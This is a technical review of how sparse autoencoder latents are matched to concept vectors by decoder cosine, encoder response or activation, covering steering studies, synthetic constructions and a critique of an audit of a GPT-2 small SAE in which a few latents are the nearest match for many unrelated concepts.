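Selecting latents by their effect on the output requires running the model with each candidate amplified. If cosine similarity with a concept vector could predict which latents steer, researchers could skip that step. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, say that cosine with a probe's direction correlates with steering effectiveness. But they plot cosine against each latent's rank by activation statistics, such as the difference in mean activation. They don't measure how well each latent steers, so the plot shows only that two ways of choosing latents tend to agree.

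Their more direct evidence comes from adding latents whose decoder columns resemble those of the top-ranked ones. This improved steering in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but typically by only about one percentage point. The gains suggest that latents with similar decoder columns have similar effects, as expected if an SAE splits a concept among several latents.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest dose of each latent that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder columns had many close neighbours needed smaller doses. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55, and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where its magnitude was at most 0.27. In Qwen3-8B, among latents that could reach the 10-point threshold, geometry didn't predict which needed smaller doses.

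This measures closeness to other latents, but Khan and colleagues also offer a clue about closeness to a concept vector. Adding one decoder column to the activation also moves it along every similar column. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents had an average cosine of 0.129 with a general refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of latents that were hard to steer. Having many close neighbours therefore seems to help when they are also about refusal. All the latents had already passed tests of firing and output effect, so geometry only ranked an existing shortlist.

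Decoder geometry may also help predict the side effects of steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) combines it with firing patterns and the tokens each latent promotes. The combination outperforms firing frequency or activation strength alone at predicting how cleanly a latent will steer, but this doesn't show how much the geometry contributes.

Sometimes steering fails because of the concept vector rather than the latent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that a difference-in-means vector steers well when the model's output layer can read the concept linearly, and fails when the concept is present only in a nonlinear form. A latent that perfectly matches a vector that fails this way would fail too. Measuring linear readability in a small Qwen model also predicted which concepts would steer in larger Qwen and Llama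 models, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.85, so a quick check on one model can rule out some concepts early.

The type of concept vector matters as well, though the evidence is mixed. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a question correctly, the probe steered about as well as the difference in means in two of three models. Liu and colleagues found that a probe steered better than the difference in means in four of six comparisons, but they didn't hold side effects equal. In one of the other two, the probe raised Gemma-2-2B's success rate only from 41% to 42%, while the difference in means raised it to 60%.

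### How far the purpose decides the match

A monitor depends almost entirely on whether the latent fires for the concept. A decoder cosine of 0.9997 doesn't make latent 78 a detector of feature 8. An encoder match is more relevant, but the fired fraction directly measures whether the latent responds.

For steering, the decoder column is the right vector to compare with the concept vector, and the sign of their cosine matters. But outside a toy model, a close match doesn't guarantee that the column will affect later layers as intended. There is stronger evidence for checking a latent's effect on the output than for relying on any cosine. None of these studies ranked latents by their cosine with a concept vector and then measured how well each one steered.

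The researcher's purpose is a weaker guide to where to look for candidates. Jørgensen and Hansen found good steering latents by looking at when latents fire, which need not be related to what they add to the model's activations. A researcher who wants to steer can reasonably make one shortlist from decoder cosines and another from activations on labelled text, then test both by intervention.

Switching a latent off removes a concept only if the latent fires when the concept is present and its decoder column carries the concept. A safeguard that steers along a latent's column when that latent fires has the same two requirements. If the best detector and the best steering vector belong to different latents, the safeguard can use the first latent to decide when to steer and the second latent's column to steer.

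## How often weight-based and activation-based matches agree

Matching by encoder rows, decoder columns or activations usually identifies the same latent when the SAE contains a near-copy of the target. The methods agree much less when the best cosine is below about 0.5, as it is for many concept vectors. Almost all the evidence comes from comparing the latents of two SAEs, which makes the methods look more consistent than they would be for a concept vector.

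### Comparing latents with latents

Two latents from SAEs trained on the same layer allow three like-for-like comparisons: column with column, row with row, and firing with firing. The usual measure for firing is activation similarity,

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

where the averages run over tokens. It is 1 if the latents always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire on the same token.

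Unrelated latents can have an activation similarity well above 0. If two on/off latents fire independently on shares $p$ and $q$ of tokens, their similarity is $\sqrt{pq}$. That is 0.03 if each fires on 3% of tokens, but 0.5 if each fires on half of them. In *Feature Lottery?*, the similarity between untrained and trained latents was 0.13 in a TopK SAE but 0.68 in an $L_1$ SAE with about half of its latents active on each token. Dense firing probably explains much of this gap.

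A researcher has to compare the same concept vector $v$ with both the encoder row and the decoder column, so the comparisons aren't like-for-like. Suppose two SAEs learn the same latent, with its encoder row $e_j$ and decoder column $d_j$ 60 degrees apart. The row–row and column–column cosines are both 1. But if $v$ equals the column, its cosine with the row is only 0.5, and no vector has a cosine above 0.87 with both. So even if row matches and column matches agree perfectly across SAEs, $\cos(v, e_j)$ and $\cos(v, d_j)$ can differ widely.

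### Where the measures agree

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared two of the GPT-2 SAEs from the stitching experiments, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity ($R^2 = 0.87$).

These SAEs are a favourable case, because they are small and use ReLU with an $L_1$-style penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs trained from different random seeds share more latents with an $L_1$ penalty than with TopK, and fewer as the number of latents grows.

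In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns, with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The row and column similarities were strongly correlated, and when the two pairings gave a latent different partners, both similarities were usually low.

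They counted 42% of latents as shared, meaning that both pairings gave the latent the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. This is a lower bound on how often rows and columns agree, because a latent that has the same partner in both pairings but at a cosine of 0.6 doesn't count as shared.

The pattern also holds when the training text differs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on medical questions and answers, then matched Gemma Scope latents to them. Most latents with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine. A smaller group matched one latent by encoder row and a different one by decoder column, but the paper doesn't give the size of this group.

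Latents that fire rarely or weakly seem to agree less. Suvorikova and colleagues used activation similarity to compare SAEs trained from different seeds on GPT-2 small and two other small models. They ranked latents by energy, the average squared activation. The lowest-ranked latents, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total mismatch. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the latents that fired least often had no counterpart in any of eight other SAEs. This matters for concepts such as deception, which are rare in ordinary text.

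### Identical columns that fire on different texts

Suvorikova and colleagues use two short constructions to prove that two latents can have decoder similarity 1 and activation similarity 0, or the reverse. In the first, every activation is $x = z g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ is a varying strength. Both latents have the decoder column $g$, but one fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and the other fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is above 2. The reconstruction is always exact, and the latents never fire together.

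An encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't produce a latent that rises in proportion to $z$ and then drops to 0. But it can produce a similar split if the activation also contains a signal for the context. Let $x = z g + t u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, both have length 1, $t$ is 1 in legal texts and 0 elsewhere, and $z$ is always below 10. Three latents reconstruct every activation perfectly:

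| Latent | Encoder row | Bias | Decoder column | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $g - 10u$ | 0 | $g$ | $g$ outside legal texts |
| B | $g + 10u$ | −10 | $g$ | $g$ in legal texts |
| C | $u$ | 0 | $u$ | all legal texts |

A concept vector along $g$ has a decoder cosine of 1.0 with both A and B, although each covers only some of the cases. Its encoder cosine with each is only 0.10. Replacing A and B with a single latent would leave the loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss does not favor removing the split.

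In the opposite construction, $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Two latents with decoder columns $g_1$ and $g_2$ both fire with strength $z$, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder cosine is 0. Training should discourage this inside a single SAE, because one latent along $g_1 + g_2$ would be sparser. But a concept vector doesn't come from the SAE's training, so a probe could point along $g_2$ while a latent's decoder column is $g_1$. Comparing activations on labelled text would then match the concept to that latent, but comparing decoder cosines would not.

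Absorption can make the two methods choose different latents. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which a specific latent in a second SAE has absorbed a share $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy. The original general latent then has two possible matches in that SAE. The weakened general latent has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original and an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$. The absorbing latent has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{\varphi}$, and its decoder cosine is 0.71 if it writes the general and specific features equally strongly. At $\varphi = 0.9$, decoder matching picks the weakened general latent (1.0 against 0.71), whereas activation matching picks the absorbing latent (0.95 against 0.32). The two methods disagree whenever $\varphi$ is above one half.

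The paper also considers causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is switched off. If the rest of the model were linear, with a matrix $J$ mapping activations to outputs, this would be

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{jk}\,\cos(J d_j, J d_k).$$

Two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0, however similar their decoder columns are. Two decoder columns with a cosine of 0.98 can have exactly opposite effects if the direction they share has no effect on the model. These proofs show that such mismatches can occur, but not how often they do.

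### Why agreement weakens at low cosines

If two columns each have a cosine of $c$ with a concept vector, their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. At $c = 0.95$ that minimum is 0.81, so the leading candidates are all similar and the choice among them matters little. At $c = 0.3$ the minimum is −0.82, so two equally good matches can point in nearly opposite directions.

Shared components also produce moderate cosines between latents that fire on very different text. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, to break each column into simpler parts. The parts of an "Einstein" latent's column included science, famous people and Germany. On average, four parts per column explained 55% of the variation. If the four parts were perpendicular and contributed equally, each would have a cosine of about 0.37 with the column. A concept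 vector for "German" could therefore have a cosine of 0.37 with the "Einstein" latent, even though that latent fires on only a tiny share of text about Germany.

Paulo and Belrose give examples of matched pairs at different cosine similarities. In a pair at 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. These examples exaggerate the contrast because, for pairs below 0.7, Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose a partner with a poor explanation.

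The meaning of a moderate cosine also depends on the SAE. Leask and colleagues set their stitching threshold at 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs but at 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so a cosine of 0.5 would count as a match only in Gemma Scope.

Few comparisons of these methods use a concept vector. One that does ranked latents for the Qwen3-1.7B refusal vector by decoder cosine, encoder response and difference in activation. Only latent 2191 was in the top eight of all three rankings. Even one shared latent out of 32,768 is far more than chance would produce, but most of the candidates depended on the ranking method.

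### Columns that stay near their starting directions

In *Feature Lottery?*, the cosine between an SAE's random initial columns and its trained ones is 0.895, more likely because the columns barely moved than because the dictionary is large. The paper attributes the figure partly to dictionary size, arguing that 2,048 columns in 768 dimensions are enough to closely match every random vector. But the best match among 2,048 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.12.

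Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most decoder columns in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B were still close to their random starting directions after 5% of training. By then the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end of training.

This can inflate decoder matches between SAEs that start from the same seed. If two columns each have a cosine of 0.895 with a shared starting direction and otherwise move in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is $0.895^2$, or 0.80, so they would pass a threshold of 0.7 without having learned anything in common. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one seed for the whole Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

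A concept vector doesn't share a starting direction with the SAE, so its cosines don't get this boost.

### Useful latents with random columns

Korznikov and colleagues then tested how well SAEs perform when parts of them cannot learn. They trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the columns stay at random values, while the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each column must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
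- Frozen encoder: the rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is that of the single latent that best separates labelled texts, and chance is 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

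| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version came close to the trained SAE on every measure, and the paper's headline comparisons use whichever version did best on each one. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, which scored 0.69 against 0.72 for the trained SAE. The editing result (0.73 against 0.72) and the interpretability result (0.88 against 0.90) come from the soft-frozen decoder. Interpretability here measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firing from a description.

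The frozen decoder in the table also benefited from having random columns that followed the covariance of real activations. When the columns were uniformly random, probing accuracy was 0.67. Decoder matching can't work on that SAE, because its best column would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with any concept vector. But a latent chosen using labelled text still kept about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. In layer 19, it kept about two thirds, with an accuracy of 0.71 compared with 0.81 for the trained SAE.

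A latent can therefore detect a concept in real activations even if its decoder column looks nothing like the concept vector. The frozen encoder supports a similar but weaker conclusion about encoder rows. However, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, a dictionary this large gives many chances for a latent to match a concept by luck. Across layers, models and SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons. These experiments show that decoder and activation matches can disagree on real data, but they don't measure how often this happens in an ordinary SAE, whose decoder columns can change during training.

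### Tests with known features

Synthetic data could settle how often the methods agree, because the researcher knows the direction of each feature and when it is present. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. But the test matched latents to features by decoder cosine alone, so a latent that fired reliably for a feature counted as a failure if its decoder column pointed in a different direction.

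Chanin's experiment with 35 synthetic SAEs measured both decoder quality and firing accuracy, but it correlated each with probe accuracy rather than with the other. The reported rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.31 are consistent with a correlation between decoder quality and firing accuracy anywhere from −0.46 to 0.90. Even the exact correlation wouldn't show how often the two methods choose the same latent, because it would compare whole SAEs rather than individual latents.

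Bal's toy model comes closest to a direct test. In the second run, 35 of the 40 latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.90 fired for their feature at least some of the time, and the other five were all matches that ignored the sign. This is good agreement, but it covers only near-perfect matches in eight dimensions. None of these three studies reports how often encoder rows, decoder columns and firing select the same latent for a known feature.

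## A test on GPT-2: one latent matched to astronomy, cryptography and law

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, making each concept vector from a few prompts. One latent was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal reads this as a sign that the SAE has too few latents to keep distant concepts apart, but the concept vectors are at least as likely to be the cause.

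### Eighty-three concepts and seven matches

The SAE works on the activations that enter layer 8. It has 24,576 latents, or 32 for each of the 768 dimensions. According to its model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, its developers trained it on 300 million tokens of web text with an $L_1$ penalty and untied weights.

For each concept, Bal wrote 8 prompts with it and 8 without it. The concepts ranged from geography and the natural sciences to sports and trades such as beekeeping and glassblowing. Bal recorded the activation at the last token of every prompt, computed the difference in means for each concept, and chose the latent with the highest unsigned decoder cosine. The toy model's threshold of 0.90 was too strict for vectors this rough, so Bal lowered it to 0.5.

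Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched latents never fired for its concept. That is 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The evidence that the latent never fires is also weak, because it comes from the last tokens of eight prompts. A latent that fires on 31% of such tokens would be inactive on all eight about one time in twenty, and a latent that fires on "telescope" in the middle of a prompt would count as never firing. This SAE uses ReLU, so higher activations in other latents can't have set this one to zero. A negative cosine could explain why it didn't fire, but Bal doesn't report the sign.

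Interventions on the seven latents had little specific effect. Bal put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2, ablated or steered the matched latent, and compared the effect on words typical of its concept with the effect on words typical of the other concepts. The median specificity was 1.63 for ablation and 2.23 for steering, where 1 means equal effects on both sets of words. Both 95% intervals extend below 1.

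Latent 14149 was the nearest match for eight concepts, with both positive and negative cosines, ranging from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value. Latents 4504 and 17413 were each nearest for five concepts, and latent 17241 for four. The paper's abstract mentions dozens of concepts, and these four latents account for 22. The same few latents recurred in smaller sets of 33 and 48 concepts. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one set, but it could still come from a flaw in the recipe, which would affect every set.

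### What chance would produce

If the 24,576 decoder columns were independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the best unsigned match for a concept vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Real columns are not independent, but that hardly matters. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) proves a bound that holds for any arrangement of $p$ directions in $d$ dimensions. The best absolute cosine with a uniformly random direction is very unlikely to be much above

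$$\sqrt{1 - p^{-2/(d-1)}},$$

which is 0.16 here. Even the weakest of latent 14149's eight matches is nearly twice that.

Random directions would also rarely share a nearest latent. The 83 concepts form 3,403 pairs, and if every latent were equally likely to be nearest, the expected number of pairs sharing one would be about 0.14. In fact, 54 pairs share one of the four latents above.

So uniformly random directions do not explain the collisions. But the bound assumes that the concept vector is equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of a difference between two averages of real activations. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so even a meaningless difference between them tends to lie along those few directions. If the concept vectors were confined to 50 dimensions, the same formula would give 0.58, which is above Bal's threshold for a recovered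 concept. The chance level for this experiment therefore has to come from GPT-2's own activations.

### A negative match is not a detector

Some of latent 14149's eight cosines are negative, which means the latent moves the reconstruction away from the corresponding concepts when it fires. A negative cosine with a difference in means shows that the column's direction is stronger in the prompts without the concept, so it reflects those prompts more than the concept.

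The latent's inactivity isn't a useful signal either. Neuronpedia reports that latent 17413 fires on 0.443% of tokens in ordinary web text, so it is inactive on the other 99.6%, whatever their topic. Because the encoder row and decoder column differ, the encoder row might still respond to a concept that the decoder column points away from, but a negative decoder cosine is no reason to expect that.

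In the toy model, negative matches came from pairs of features with opposite directions, with cosines above 0.98. Neither law nor astronomy is an obvious opposite of another topic on the list, and cosines of 0.30 to 0.70 are too low to show that two concepts share an axis.

### Too few latents

In principle, the SAE could have too few latents to represent each concept separately. Leask and colleagues found many latents in larger GPT-2 SAEs that had no counterpart in smaller ones. If this SAE had no latent for either law or cryptography, the nearest match for both might be a more general latent, such as one for formal or technical writing.

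But then the general latent should match both concepts positively, and Bal found both positive and negative matches. Law and astronomy are also common topics on the web, so it would be surprising if none of the 24,576 latents were specific to them. Beekeeping and glassblowing are more likely to lack their own latents.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence against a shortage of latents as the cause of sharing. It takes words with two senses and counts the latents that fire for both senses without distinguishing them. In an SAE with about 32,000 latents, these made up 18% to 32% of a word's active latents, depending on the layer. In an SAE four times as large, they made up 22% to 33%, so adding latents didn't reduce the sharing. The comparison is loose, though, because a latent for the word itself should fire for both senses, whereas astronomy and law are not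 two senses of one word.

A more direct test would use the SAEs Dorrell lists with 768, 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents, trained on the same layer and text with the same penalty. If a shortage of latents causes the collisions, they should become steadily rarer from the smallest SAE to the one with 24,576 latents. A few of the extra collisions in the smallest SAE would be due to chance, since 83 random directions would produce about 4 shared pairs among 768 latents.

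### One latent with several meanings

Latent 14149 could also respond to several unrelated things. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents in Gemma-2-2B whose meaning seems to depend on the text. Two of them, which have nearly opposite directions, separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

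Sun and colleagues tested this by steering with each latent and asking a language model which latent's examples the output resembled. The model couldn't tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 71% when they came from other documents. A latent like this could be involved in astronomy in one prompt and law in another, so no single label would describe it.

These latents are dense, which Sun and colleagues define as firing on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are plausible hubs, since many come in opposite pairs that reconstruct directions the model uses all the time. One pair in Gemma lies mostly along the direction in which activations vary most. Dense latents also form opposite pairs in GPT-2 small. An SAE trained on activations without the dense latents' directions learned almost no dense latents, so they reflect the activations rather than a quirk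 of training.

At least two of the colliding latents are not dense. Neuronpedia's automatic labels for latent 17413 are "descriptions of visual scenes" and "sentences that end with a period". Latent 17241 fires on about 1% of tokens, and its labels are about space exploration, science and technology. It promotes words such as "Engineers", "NASA" and "Radiation". Bal doesn't name the four concepts matched to it. If they are all sciences or technical trades, it makes sense that they share a general latent, and that latent has only one meaning.

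### Concept vectors that share a direction

The eight concept vectors matched to latent 14149 can't all be perpendicular to one another, although their topics seem unrelated. If they were, their squared cosines with any one direction would add up to at most 1. But one cosine is 0.70 and the other seven are at least 0.30, so the squares add up to at least $0.49 + 7 \times 0.09 = 1.12$.

Even a slight overlap among all the concept vectors can produce a hub. If the vectors are scaled to length 1 and $c$ is their average, a decoder column that points along $c$ has an average cosine of $\|c\|$ with them. $\|c\|^2$ is the average of all their pairwise cosines, counting each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. So if 83 vectors have an average cosine of 0.08 with one another, a column along their average has an average cosine of 0.30 with them. For any concept without a good match of its own, that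 would be higher than the cosine of any other latent. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) uses this relationship to show that central points become hubs under both cosine similarity and ordinary distance. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls hubs that arise purely from high-dimensional geometry "nuisance hubs", because being nearest to them need not mean being close in any useful sense.

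With 8 prompts on each side, the noise in a difference in means has covariance $\Sigma/8 + \Sigma/8 = \Sigma/4$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group. If all 768 dimensions had the same standard deviation $s$, the noise would have a typical length of $\sqrt{768/4}\,s$, or about $14s$. The concept would have to move the average activation that far to account for half of the vector's squared length. Scherbakov and colleagues found poor agreement between vectors made from 8 stories per side, even though they averaged each story over many tokens. Vectors made from single tokens are probably noisier, although GPT-2 is a very different model from theirs.

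If the variance were equal in every dimension, the noise would spread evenly and create no hubs. But if a tenth of the variance lies along one direction, about a tenth of the noise does too, and a vector of pure noise will typically have a cosine of about 0.3 with that direction, equally likely to be positive or negative. A latent whose column lies along such a direction would be the nearest match for many unrelated concepts, with positive cosines for some and negative for others, which is the pattern Bal found.

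A few coordinates of GPT-2's activations have such large values that they dominate similarity measures. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them rogue dimensions and finds that they are especially sensitive to full stops and to the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens from later positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.623. A difference in means cancels a constant value in a rogue dimension, but not an imbalance between the two groups.

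Suppose a final full stop shifts the activation by a vector of length 20, and 6 of the 8 positive prompts end with a full stop but only 4 of the 8 negative prompts do. The concept vector then gains a component of length $0.25 \times 20 = 5$. If the rest of the vector is perpendicular to this and has length 10, its cosine with the full-stop direction is 0.45. Reversing the counts makes it −0.45. Bal doesn't say how the prompts end, but every concept vector comes from last tokens, so it is suspicious when a latent that fires at the ends of sentences matches five different concepts. Latent 17413 may fire often on the last tokens used in the audit even if it doesn't count as dense over all text.

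Token position could have a similar effect. Dorrell found that latent 16021 in the same SAE fires on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions of a text and almost never after that. It isn't one of the four latents Bal names, but if the positive prompts for a concept were longer than the negative ones, a latent like it could match the concept because of prompt length alone.

Bal also tried a set of 73 concepts that included countries, using the same eight sentences for every country and changing only the name. Collisions became more common and fewer concepts passed the bar. Bal writes in the introduction that a controlled comparison, presumably this one, rules out prompt templates as the cause. It rules them out as the only cause, since collisions persisted in the varied set of 83. But it also shows that prompt wording can increase collisions with the same SAE. Some of the increase may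 come from a latent for countries in general, since countries are also related in meaning.

A difference in style between the positive and negative prompts, such as encyclopedic positive prompts and conversational negative ones, would also give the vectors a common component. But it would push every concept vector the same way, so it can't explain the mixed signs. Noise and chance imbalances can explain them, and are the best explanation for latent 14149 on the published evidence. Latent 17241 looks more like an ordinary general latent, though the evidence doesn't settle either case.

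### Tests that would separate the explanations

Bal did not compare the concept vectors with encoder rows or search for the latents whose firing best predicts the labels. For the colliding matches, the paper doesn't report the fraction of prompts on which the latent fired, so we can't tell whether latent 14149 fires on any of the prompts about astronomy, cryptography or law. Running those prompts through the encoder once would show whether it does.

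Shuffling the labels would show how often latent 14149 comes first by chance, which the test did not measure. For each concept, a researcher would put 4 positive and 4 negative prompts in one group and the rest in the other, then find the latent nearest to the difference in means. The concept cancels out exactly in this difference, which leaves only noise and accidental imbalances. There are 4,900 ways to form the first group, more than enough for the estimate.

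These shuffles also cancel any consistent difference in style between positive and negative prompts, so they can't detect one. Subtracting the average of all 83 concept vectors from each vector would remove a difference that the concepts share. Whitening deals with noise and outlier dimensions, by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction before the researcher takes the cosine:

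$$\frac{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} d_j}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}\,\sqrt{d_j^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d_j}}.$$

The researcher has to estimate $\Sigma$ from ordinary text because 16 prompts are far too few. After whitening, a vector of pure noise should have a best cosine of about 0.15, as a random direction would. A simpler remedy is to write more prompts; 128 on each side would make the noise a quarter as long.

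Finally, the researcher could use new labelled texts to test what the latents detect. They would choose the latent with the best $F_1$ for each concept, then score it and latent 14149 on held-out texts. The negatives should include neighbouring topics, such as politics for law. In the image study by Klotz and colleagues, one matched latent captured a bird's orange colouring but not which part of the body was orange. Easy negatives would not reveal an error like that.

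| Test | Too few latents | One latent with several meanings | Flawed concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 14149 is rarely nearest | 14149 is rarely nearest | 14149 is often nearest, with both signs |
| Centred or whitened vectors | Concepts still share a latent | Concepts still share 14149 | Most collisions disappear |
| Encoder ranking | A general latent leads for related concepts | 14149 ranks high for all its concepts, with positive cosines | 14149 has no consistent rank or sign |
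| $F_1$ on held-out text | No latent detects the concept well | 14149 has good recall but poor precision for several concepts | 14149 does badly, and another latent does well |
| SAEs of different widths | Fewer collisions in wider SAEs | No clear trend | Collisions persist at every width |

More than one of the explanations can be true, and different latents may have different causes. The $F_1$ test is the most informative because it doesn't use the concept vectors. If a separate latent detects astronomy with an $F_1$ of 0.9, the SAE is large enough to give astronomy its own latent, and the search used the wrong direction. The encoder ranking is the weakest of the five tests because it uses the same noisy vectors as the decoder ranking.

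### One latent per concept

Bal deliberately used greedy matching, which gives each concept its nearest latent even if another concept already has it, because a one-to-one assignment would hide these collisions. The Hungarian algorithm, which Paulo and Belrose used to pair the latents of two SAEs, could produce such an assignment, with a separate latent for each of the 83 concepts.

Suppose astronomy has a cosine of 0.45 with latent 14149 and 0.30 with a real astronomy latent, while law has 0.40 with latent 14149 and 0.20 with an unrelated latent. Greedy matching gives both concepts latent 14149. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine gives astronomy its own latent and law latent 14149, for a total of 0.70, against 0.65 if astronomy gets latent 14149 and law gets the unrelated one. Astronomy's match is now correct by luck, but law is still matched to the hub, and the finished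 table would not show that this match is wrong.

Removing latent 14149 from the candidates would probably not help either. The concept vectors would still share a direction, and another latent would be closest to it. *GICDM* (2026), which deals with hubs in the evaluation of image generators and similar models, notes that when the most central points are removed, the next most central become hubs.

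One-to-one assignment makes more sense for comparing two SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that it gave only slightly lower average cosines than greedy matching, and that most of the latents they counted as shared were about as well aligned either way. Concepts chosen by a researcher may not each have a separate latent. Astronomy and space travel might both belong with latent 17241, and a one-to-one rule would force one of them onto a worse match. Greedy matching shows this overlap, especially if the researcher reports how many other concepts share each latent and how close the second-best match was.
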